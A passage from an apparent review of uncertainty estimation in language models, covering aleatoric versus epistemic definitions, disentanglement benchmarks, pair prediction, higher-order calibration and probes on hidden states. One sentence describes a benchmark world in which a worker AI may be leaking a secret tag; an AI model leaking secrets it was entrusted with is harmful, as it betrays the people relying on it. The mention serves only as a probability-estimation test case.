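Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but Kirchhof and colleagues point out that this depends on the class of models a researcher allows. They use the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Suppose that y is exactly x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and its mean squared error is

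1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089

More data will never reduce this error, so researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model in the class count all of it as aleatoric. Those who define aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the data count none of the error as aleatoric, because a quadratic curve fits the data perfectly. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part, so the choice of definition changes both numbers.

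Even in a coin toss, the standard example of chance, the uncertainty depends on what the observer can know. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) make the same point about dice in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*.

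Young (2026) gives a proof of this objection in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof, a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples come from region A, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. The question comes from region B, where the label equals J. The training data carry no information about J, so the mutual information between J and the question's label stays at 0.69 nats however much data the learner collects from region A. A single example from region B reduces it to zero.

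The standard formula classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition does not, because it requires epistemic uncertainty to disappear with more training data. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

Missing facts in language models often resemble the second kind. Looking up sotorasib in a reference work will help, while training on more text that never mentions it will not. The transition between the two kinds is also gradual. If a share η of the training examples comes from region B, the average uncertainty left after n examples is 0.69 × (1 − η)ⁿ. If one example in a million comes from region B, 0.63 nats remain after 100,000 examples.

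So "reducible" has no meaning until someone specifies the means of reducing the uncertainty. Whether those means work is then a factual question, and in Young's example it has a definite answer for each region.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that measurements barely separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They cite rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These figures come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which tested image classifiers but no language models. It applied the usual split into expected entropy and mutual information to twelve methods. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, a large image collection, and eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93 on the smaller CIFAR-10. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as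 the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, which is supposed to be an epistemic task.

Two numbers can be highly correlated and still measure different things. Suppose one ensemble member assigns a probability of 0.99 to an easy image's correct label and another assigns 0.98. For a hard image, they assign 0.9 and 0.5. Expected entropy rises from 0.08 nats for the easy image to 0.51 for the hard one, and mutual information rises from 0.001 to 0.10. Both rise because hard images tend to lower each network's confidence and also make the networks' predictions differ more.

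Mucsányi and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the correlation was unavoidable. Some is expected because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so networks get less training on them. The researchers treated disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and its correlation with the networks' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. Noise in either measure would lower this figure, so the unavoidable part could be larger. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an estimator that detects unfamiliar images and the ordinary classifier's own uncertainty, which tracks annotator disagreement about as well as most methods do.

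They therefore blame the formulas, and the pair with a correlation of 0.15 is good evidence that separate tools can do better. But the pair is not yet a general solution, because the researchers trained the detector on distortions as severe as those in the test, and its advantage vanished when they made the distortions stronger.

Other results suggest that the estimates are faulty. In three of four tests by Wimmer and colleagues, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added training data, although the noise in the images did not change. Young proves that when training determines a single best predictor, disagreement between ensemble members shrinks to zero even if the true mutual information does not.

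### When the model can ask

Image classifiers have to work with the picture they get, whereas a chatbot can ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this the main reason why the old labels, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", fail. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country. The uncertainty is aleatoric if one considers only the conversation so far, which doesn't specify the country. But if the chatbot can ask which country the user means, a short reply removes the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic.

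The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. On that view, the uncertainty about the country is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, and then it becomes aleatoric. If the chatbot later generates another useful question, the label changes back.

The change can also go the other way. If someone heard "Gimme Shelter" in a bar and does not know which version it was, asking them will not help. A question that seemed easy to clarify is then like the coin toss, at least for these two people.

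The task itself may be unclear too. A user who pastes in an email without instructions might want a summary, a translation or a reply. For a set of possible tasks t, the probability of the next token y after the text x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

Even a model that could do each task perfectly would be uncertain here. Kirchhof and colleagues consider this uncertainty neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. More training data would not remove it, because it arises only when the user writes the message.

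This is a strong argument against attaching a permanent label to a question, since a perfect model that can ask for clarification could often resolve the ambiguity in prompts that Liu and colleagues class as aleatoric. It is a weaker argument against the claim that uncertainty has sources, because in the film example the unstated country causes the uncertainty both before and after the label changes.

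### Categories defined by the remedy

Kirchhof and colleagues largely accept the counter-position they set out. They agree that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" convey the rough aim of a method and help researchers decide which training data to collect. They ask only that anyone who uses the terms define them and state what the estimate is for. They also accept that a plain number is better than an explanation when the recipient is another program. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post version of the argument, recommends starting from the sources of uncertainty or from the practical task. It cites a 2023 survey by Joris Baan and other language researchers that lists eleven sources.

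A more constructive reply is to define each category of uncertainty by what would help, as Taparia and colleagues do when they match each source with a remedy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) provides a mathematical basis, starting with a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is the loss that the decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part is how much they expect new data to lower that loss.

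Their definition also applies to information from a user or a search. Suppose again that the two performances of "Gimme Shelter" are equally likely, and that the model gives the right singer a probability of 0.9 for each one. The user has one performance in mind, and a search would show who sang in each one.

| What the system does before answering | Entropy left (nats) | Chance of a wrong answer |
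|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Searches | 0.69 | 50% |
| Asks the user | 0.33 | 10% |
| Asks the user and searches | 0 | 0% |

Searching alone does not reduce the uncertainty, because the model still does not know which performance the user means. After the user has answered, the same search removes the last 0.33 nats, so there is no unique way to divide the 0.69 nats between the ambiguity and the gap in knowledge. Yet both are real, since the system must resolve both to be certain of the answer. In the same way, nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width, although changing either one changes the area.

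Sources of uncertainty can therefore overlap and still each exist, but their separate contributions will not always add up to the total uncertainty.

Defining sources of uncertainty by their remedies creates a problem for interpretability. A model may never have learned a fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. A search helps in both cases, so they fall into the same category, but they probably look different inside the network. A probe trained to detect one could miss the other.

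### Classifying one question

The question "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" is ambiguous, and its answer is little known. Taparia and colleagues point out that "first" could mean his first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen, and that the model may also lack the fact. Only they discuss this question, so the other entries in the last column come from applying each definition to it.

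| Taxonomy | Categories | Matthau's first film |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Data, model | Data only, because the model must choose one label |
| Nan and colleagues | Ambiguity, knowledge gap | Both |
| Taparia and colleagues | Input ambiguity, knowledge gap, decoding randomness | Input ambiguity and possibly a knowledge gap |
| Young | Aleatoric, reducible by more of the same data, reducible only by other data | The last category for both problems, if the user can explain and the training text lacks the fact |
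| Liu and colleagues | Input, reasoning, parameters, prediction | Input and parameters, and also prediction if sampled answers differ |
| Ou and colleagues | Input, parameters, token distribution, decoding | Input and parameters, which then affect the other two |
| *U-Space* | Ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence, general uncertainty | Ambiguity for the wording, incompleteness for the missing fact |

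Most of these taxonomies account for both problems. The exception is Ren and colleagues' scheme, which would mark a model wrong for correctly reporting a missing fact if the benchmark counts the question as ambiguous. The four-part schemes mix causes with effects. Ou and colleagues acknowledge this, describing uncertainty as passing from the input and the parameters to the token distribution and then to decoding. They treat uncertain reasoning as a consequence of these four, whereas Liu and colleagues make it a separate category.

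The names cause more confusion than the number of categories. Lee and colleagues use "aleatoric", the traditional name for irreducible uncertainty, for the part that clarification removes, and they treat the rest as a proxy for the model's irreducible uncertainty. For the Matthau question, the doubt that a user could settle in one reply would then be called aleatoric, and the doubt that a film encyclopedia could settle would count as irreducible. Hou and colleagues call the part that remains after clarification epistemic.

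Papers can also assign the same measurement to different sources of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues list semantic entropy as a measure of prediction uncertainty, Ou and colleagues list it under decoding and the token distribution, and Taparia and colleagues use it for all three sources they distinguish.

Gemma 3 27B gave the same wrong film every time, so its answers contained almost no uncertainty to classify. In addition to disagreement and average entropy, the framework of Alamri and colleagues accounts for such errors with a "grounding" term, the distance between a model's prediction and reality. When a model is certain and wrong, the first two terms are zero and only the grounding term reflects the error, but computing it requires knowing the right answer.

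## Whether the source can be identified from the model alone

Researchers might be able to find the source of a model's uncertainty without knowing the right answer, whereas they need the right answer to find the grounding term of Alamri and colleagues. But even if everyone agreed on a definition of the source, the model's outputs or hidden states might not contain enough information to tell which source is causing the uncertainty.

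### Two explanations for the same 50/50

Suppose a model gives heads and tails a probability of 50% each. It may be certain that the coin is fair, or certain that it is a trick coin with the same image on both sides but uncertain which image. The prediction is the same in both cases, and so is any score that depends only on the prediction, such as its entropy or highest probability. The trick coin resembles the question about sotorasib, where the answer is fixed but the model is uncertain what it is.

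Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a general version of this. Like Bakman and colleagues, they define epistemic uncertainty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, in this case the gap between the true distribution p* and the model's prediction p:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(i) ln[p*(i) / p(i)]

If the true distribution equals p, the gap is zero. If the answer the model considers least likely is certain, the gap is −ln p(min), which is at least ln K when there are K possible answers. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish them. A 50/50 prediction could have a gap of 0 or 0.69 nats, and a 90/10 prediction could have a gap of 0 or 2.30 nats.

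The proof applies to a single prediction for a single question. It doesn't apply to clarification ensembling, which changes the prompt and compares several predictions. But this method helps only with ambiguity and still can't distinguish the drug case from the coin case.

Tomov and colleagues also explain why entropy does so well on ordinary trivia. If every question has exactly one right answer, the gap is just −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads out its probability cannot give much of it to the right answer. For example, with two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the gap is at least 0.22. Low entropy is a weaker guide because a model can be certain and wrong, but it usually means a small gap if the model is accurate on average. These guarantees disappear once a question may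 have several right answers.

### Comparing two real answers

A second answer to the same question can help distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, while two tosses of a trick coin always agree. Two reference works that independently report what sotorasib targets should also agree.

Sampling the model twice does not identify the source of its uncertainty. Both answers come from the same 50/50 distribution, so they agree half the time whether the model represents the coin as fair or as a trick coin. To distinguish these cases, the two answers have to come from the process that the model predicts.

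The rate of agreement also distinguishes intermediate cases. If the average chance of heads is one half, two tosses agree with probability 0.5 + 2V, where V is the variance of the chance of heads under the model's distribution over coins.

| What the model knows about the coin | Predicted chance of heads | Variance | Chance that two tosses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.083 | 67% |
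| It favours one side 90/10, but either side is possible | 50% | 0.16 | 82% |
| Both sides are the same | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |

For the singer question, the result depends on what the people answering know. If two people each guess which performance of "Gimme Shelter" the user means, they agree about half the time, and the question looks like the fair coin. If the user has told them both which one, they always agree, and the question looks like one about a missing fact. A pair of answers therefore shows whether the people who gave them shared information that the model lacks, but not whether that information came from the user or from a reference work.

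Independence matters too. Two web pages that copied the same claim will agree even if experts are divided.

### Pair prediction

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses two independent answers to each question to train a model. The model learns to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. The paper compares the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Seeing the previous toss doesn't help someone predict a coin they know is fair, but if they know a trick coin always lands on the same side and don't know which, they can learn it from one toss.

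Once training is complete, only the model is needed. It produces an answer y, and the program computes the probability of y twice, first from the question alone, p₁(y), and then with y supplied as if another person had given it, p₂(y | y). Two measures follow:

V(y) = p₁(y) × [p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)]

C(y) = p₁(y) / p₂(y | y)

For the fair coin, seeing "heads" leaves the probability at 0.5, so V is 0 and C is 1. For the trick coin, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.25 and C is 0.5.

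The guarantees hold if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that its predicted probabilities for pairs match how often those pairs occur. Johnson and colleagues prove that V then equals the average squared difference between the model's probability for an answer and the true probability. They also prove that the share of the model's answers that the real process would never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. For the trick coin, this limit is 50%, and half of the model's guesses are impossible. C is a cautious measure, so the limit can be higher than the actual share. For the coin that favours one side 90/10, C is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61, so the limit is 39%, although both heads and tails are possible.

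Johnson and colleagues tested V on images, each labelled by more than 50 people. Ensembles underestimated their own errors, while training on pairs gave accurate estimates even after the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling part of each image.

| Method | Original images: predicted error | Original images: actual error | Harder images: predicted error | Harder images: actual error |
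|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled, but its members' predictions differed no more than before. The members had apparently all failed in similar ways, much like the copies of one language model that had the same gaps in knowledge.

For language, the researchers trained a small model from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "Sure, that's six" or "That's an even number". When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.008. This rose to 0.032 when the researchers showed it the same sentence as another person's answer. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a C of 0.25. The first probability was low partly because a digit can be described in many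 ways, but the division largely cancels this effect.

The share of false statements was usually below the limit that C implied. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 for a few malformed sentences. Calibration over all possible pairs of sentences is hard to achieve. The experiment also used a model with only 19 million parameters and an invented task. Large language models would need many prompts with two independent answers each. Johnson and colleagues think collecting such data for fine-tuning may be feasible, but they did not test it.

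The copying test on the LLaMA and Pythia models also placed a model's guess in its prompt, but the models were not trained on pairs. Without that training, a model may copy too much or too little for unrelated reasons, which may be why the test barely worked for Pythia.

Another of their experiments shows how the choice of pairs determines what counts as missing knowledge. A model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts could always see which part was unsafe, but the model could see it only half of the time. Both demonstrations in each pair had the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept only those around it. If the two demonstrations had had different unsafe patches, the model's uncertainty about the patch would have counted as randomness.

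### Higher-order calibration

Variance summarises how much the true probabilities differ, but it doesn't describe the whole range of possibilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to that range, using the example of a model that predicts whether an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast.

The scans for which the model predicts 50% may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, the ambiguous scans produce yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while the clear scans produce only yes-yes and no-no.

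A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For the ambiguous scans, it should put all its weight on 50%, and for the clear scans, it should put half on 0% and half on 100%. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the scans that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. The expected entropy in the standard formula then equals the average true randomness of those scans. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise.

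Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues use k independent labels for each scan. For yes-or-no questions, using k labels adds an error of at most 1/√k to the predicted mixture, or 0.1 with 100 labels per scan. But two labels are enough to estimate both kinds of uncertainty if one measures them with a squared-error version of entropy. One can also apply the method to an existing model by sorting its predictions into groups, collecting several labels for each example in a group and using the observed mixture as the new prediction.

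The guarantee holds only on average over the group. Suppose that half of the scans in a group are ambiguous, a quarter clearly need a cast and a quarter clearly do not. The calibrated predictor reports 0.35 nats of aleatoric and 0.35 nats of epistemic uncertainty for every scan. This is correct on average but not for any individual scan, because the ambiguous scans have 0.69 nats of true randomness and the clear ones have none. To do better, the model would have to tell the scans apart.

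Some questions also have only one observable outcome. For example, nobody can repeat a patient's illness to see whether it would end differently. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limit as inherent to the problem, because without a second outcome there is no evidence for choosing between the two explanations of the 50/50 prediction.

### What access to the internals adds

Different hidden states can produce the same output, so a probe might distinguish cases that look identical from the output alone, such as a network that represents a coin toss as random and one that represents two competing facts.

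But a difference between hidden states does not by itself show which source of uncertainty each one reflects. Suppose the hidden states for 50/50 questions fall into two clusters. Without more evidence, researchers can't tell which cluster is "chance" and which is "missing fact". To label them, they need questions whose source of uncertainty they already know. The probes on LLaMA and Pythia were trained on a larger model's predictions, and *U-Space* relied on word lists and tested its categories on specially written prompts. After this step, a program may be able to identify the source for new questions from the model alone, just as a model trained on pairs no longer needs a second person's answer.

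Examining a model alone can't always reveal why it is uncertain. If nothing in the training data or the prompt indicates whether a particular coin is fair or has two heads, the model's weights and hidden states are the same in both cases. A probe might show that the model treats the question as one about chance, but it can't show whether the model is right to do so.

### Questions with several correct answers

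Tomov and colleagues tested how well existing methods estimate gaps in knowledge when questions have several correct answers. They needed the true distribution of answers for each question, so they counted how often Wikipedia passages state each fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives shares of 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 468 questions from the dataset MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, reworded where necessary to ask for a single answer.

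The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to whichever of two questions had the larger gap. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except for the disagreement scores, which come from two ensembles of three models.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA (several) | AmbigQA (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
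| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Semantic entropy performed worse on MAQA as models got larger, with its score falling from 0.69 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B, while on TriviaQA its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93. A small model's answers often vary because it hasn't learned any of the right ones, whereas a large model's may vary because it has learned several. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, high entropy even tended to indicate a smaller gap.

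Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states also cannot capture information beyond the predictive distribution, but their results don't fully support this. On MAQA, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, although it had only about 312 training questions in each round of testing. In a simpler test, the probes only had to separate gaps above 0.69 nats from smaller ones. They reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.71 on the two datasets with several answers per question, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. The probes are clearly worse when a question has several right answers, but they are still somewhat useful, and the theorems do not cover them.

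The labels are also questionable because the measure counts a preference for one correct answer as a lack of knowledge. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right and may know the other two components, but its gap is about 2.2 nats under the researchers' rule, which gives missing answers a probability of 0.01.

Models often have such preferences. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a fair coin and respond only with the result. Both gave "heads" in every sample, with probabilities of about 0.999 and 0.998. The output distribution therefore need not reflect chance even when the prompt specifies a fair coin, and the 50/50 output assumed for the coin in these examples is an idealisation. These probabilities do not show that the models believe the coin is biased, because the prompt asked for a result, not the odds.

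Tomov and colleagues defend their counts by showing that three text collections give similar distributions and that models do better on facts that appear more often. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model would converge on these frequencies with unlimited data. They also study only variety that no clarification could remove, so the labels do not cover questions such as the one about the singer.

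Ambiguous questions appear to affect uncertainty scores less than questions with several answers do. *MAQA* (2024) found that the scores' AUROC fell much more on its questions with several answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. It attributes the difference to most ambiguous questions still asking for a single answer.

### Labels for ambiguity

Hidden states work better for recognising ambiguous questions than for measuring a gap in knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared the two types of evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. One ambiguous question in AmbigQA asks for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust, which is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor.

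| AUROC for detecting ambiguity | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Scores based on outputs | 0.54–0.55 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The AmbigQA result is good evidence that hidden states can contain information that common output scores miss about a source of uncertainty. The lack of any advantage on TriviaQA is harder to interpret because another language model produced the ambiguity labels. Some may be wrong, although earlier researchers had checked the labelling method against human judgements.

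Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used ambiguity to predict errors. When a question was probably unambiguous, high semantic entropy was a strong sign of a wrong answer. When the question was probably ambiguous, the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. They therefore trained a separate error predictor for each group and weighted the two by the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. On standard datasets, adding information about ambiguity improved the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some scores.

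These labels describe the question, not the model. They identify ambiguity but do not show whether the model also lacks the fact, and a model can be certain about a question that annotators consider ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* has a similar problem. It labels questions with a single answer "model knowledge uncertainty", but the three models in its main tests answered 65% to 69% of them correctly, so for most of those questions the model had no knowledge gap to detect. To label a gap, researchers have to test each model separately, for example by checking whether it answers correctly only after they supply the fact.

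### Exact probabilities in simulated worlds

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on invented worlds, so the true probabilities don't have to be estimated. The cases cover peer review, loan defaults and a worker AI that may be leaking a secret tag. Each case has underlying facts and a fixed rule that determines the outcome, and the model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden facts that fit the memo gives the exact probability of each outcome. For example, one healthcare company with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing has a 12.3% chance of default.

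This lets us separate a model's error from the uncertainty that remains after reading the memo. If the true probability is 50% and the model reports 50%, the gap is zero. If it reports 90%, the gap is 0.51 nats, whichever outcome occurs. Ordinary benchmarks observe only one outcome per case, so they cannot measure this gap directly. Even the exact probabilities appear slightly miscalibrated within subgroups when Dai and colleagues judge them by a finite sample of outcomes.

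However, the benchmark contains no pure chance, because revealing all the hidden facts would settle every outcome that the memo leaves uncertain. A case with a 50% probability is therefore closer to the singer question than to the coin. The size of a model's gap also doesn't explain its cause. The model may have misread the memo, failed to learn the rule from the solved examples or reported its probability badly.

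Dai and colleagues varied one possible cause, the number of examples, by giving a model called Jev more memos with known outcomes. Its probabilities improved for peer review and loan defaults but hardly changed for the leaked tag. A shortage of examples was therefore one source of its error in the first two worlds. The benchmark also has three versions of each world, which hide increasing amounts of information.

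These two controls would directly test a method that claims to identify the source of uncertainty. Hiding more facts in the memo should raise the method's score for missing input, and removing solved examples should raise its score for missing knowledge. A method that uses only the reported probability would fail whenever both changes led the model to report the same number. A method that uses hidden states could pass, but only after someone had used cases like these to learn which internal difference corresponds to which change.

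## Whether internal signals reflect the model's uncertainty or something correlated with it

A probe can learn to detect the wrong property even when researchers know the true source of uncertainty for every training question. Suppose all the training questions with missing facts are about drugs and all the ambiguous ones are about songs. A probe that detects only medical vocabulary would separate the two groups perfectly. It would also classify every question about a drug as a missing-fact case, even when the model can answer correctly.

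Researchers have studied this problem mostly in probes that predict errors. Models make more mistakes on some subjects, on harder problems, and when their reasoning is long. A probe could therefore predict errors well by detecting the subject, difficulty or length, without detecting the model's uncertainty.

### Shortcuts in the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information is what anyone could learn from the question alone, such as its subject or whether it offers two options. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it has stored the relevant fact. They count only model-side information as the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

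On common datasets, a probe can predict whether a model's answer is right without detecting the model's uncertainty. Llama 3 8B gets most questions right on some subjects and most wrong on others, so the subject predicts the result. On a question with two options, even a guess is right half the time. Some answer keys list only one of several correct answers, such as "physics" for the field of Daniel Bernoulli, and a probe can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

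To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues turned the same questions into vectors using sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, so its AUROC estimates how well correctness can be predicted from the question alone. The researchers subtracted this AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states and attributed the difference to model-side information.

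| AUROC for predicting Llama 3 8B's errors | Probe on hidden states | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts), familiar subjects | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Explain (long answers), familiar subjects | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the question-only classifier did almost as well as the probe, and the probe's AUROC fell sharply on subjects that were not in its training data. *U-Space* reports a similar drop across benchmarks. For three models, linear probes averaged between 0.75 and 0.81 on the benchmark they were trained on, but only 0.62 to 0.66 on others.

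The differences in the last column are harder to interpret. On ParaRel, the difference doubles for new subjects, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that the probe uses more model-side information when shortcuts are unavailable. On Explain, it falls by more than half. Subtraction is also a crude measure, because an AUROC of 0.83 is harder to improve than one of 0.58. If the two kinds of information were independent and their scores followed bell curves, the squares of the corresponding z-values would add up:

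z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

For familiar subjects in ParaRel, this gives 1.47 − 0.88 = 0.59, so model-side information alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78. For new subjects, it gives 0.29 − 0.04 = 0.25, or an AUROC of about 0.69. On these assumptions, the model-side signal is stronger for familiar subjects, even though their AUROC gap is smaller. The experiment shows convincingly that shortcuts inflate the scores, but it doesn't show how much self-knowledge remains without them.

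The small classifier may also miss properties of a question that Llama represents, such as how obscure a name is, and the subtraction would then count their effect as self-knowledge. When Ashuach and colleagues used another large model's hidden states for comparison, the model's own hidden states had little or no advantage.

A simpler signal held up better on new subjects. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities at the answer's first token. This gave an AUROC of 0.692 for familiar subjects in ParaRel and 0.731 for new ones, slightly better than the probe.

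Whether using information in the question counts as a shortcut depends on which source of uncertainty a method claims to detect. Ambiguity is largely a property of the question, so an ambiguity detector should flag that "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" does not specify a performance. It may use the question to do this, but it still has to work on subjects and writing styles that were not in its training data. But nobody can tell from the question about sotorasib whether a particular model has learned the drug's target, so a detector of missing knowledge has to do better than a classifier given only the question.

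### The length of the reasoning

Wrong answers usually follow longer reasoning. In the *U-Space* experiments, the median reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. Token count alone therefore predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686 across three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

To remove this effect, *U-Space* sorts answers into ten groups by length, computes the AUROC within each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. A score that only measures length then falls almost to chance.

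| AUROC for predicting errors | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Sensitivity to small random changes in the weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Honesty feature of Bakman and colleagues | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| *U-Space* score | 0.711 | 0.693 |

The *U-Space* score multiplies the mean token entropy of the reasoning by a measure of how far the hidden state at the end of the reasoning points in the four uncertainty directions. Among answers of similar length, these directions alone average 0.669, and combining them with entropy adds about 0.03 over entropy alone. The gain is modest, but the combined score was the best for all three models, so it contains information beyond length.

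The *U-Space* score also does more than detect words of doubt in the reasoning. Counting such words gave length-controlled AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59. Most of Gemma 4's reasoning texts contained none of the counted words, and the score did as well on these texts as on the full set.

Comparing only answers of similar length can, however, hide part of the effect that researchers want to detect, because uncertainty may make a model reason for longer. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the length directly. The researchers gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and filled the reasoning with counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens. The answers stayed the same. Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens kept rising, and scores that average it fell towards the low uncertainty of the counting text. The number from the four directions changed a little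 and then levelled off.

None of these tests shows whether the four categories are correct. To predict errors, *U-Space* combines the category scores into one number:

A = √[s(ambiguity)² + s(incompleteness)² + s(conflict)² + s(general)²]

Swapping the labels "ambiguity" and "incompleteness" would change neither A for any answer nor any AUROC in the table. The experiment supports the claim that the four directions together indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but it provides no evidence that a high ambiguity score means the question was ambiguous.

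### Difficulty and comparisons within one question

Question difficulty is harder to control for than length because nobody can measure it as directly. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tests difficulty in Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions are logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

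Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. An earlier version of the test used all the text before the "final answer" line, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one. The new test therefore includes only answers that had not stated a conclusion within the first 48 tokens.

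In the first results, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758 and token probabilities had 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each one to the comparison, including the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps needed. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, so the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This result depended on how the questions were divided for cross-validation, and the interval was entirely above zero in 16 of 31 random divisions.

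Comparing several of the model's answers to the same puzzle holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers, compared with 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the puzzle's difficulty.

The probe may still not be detecting doubt. In 78% of all such pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems mostly to detect that the model is about to settle on an answer quickly, and such a model may be overconfident rather than uncertain. A simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about as well as the probe, so the information was also visible in the text.

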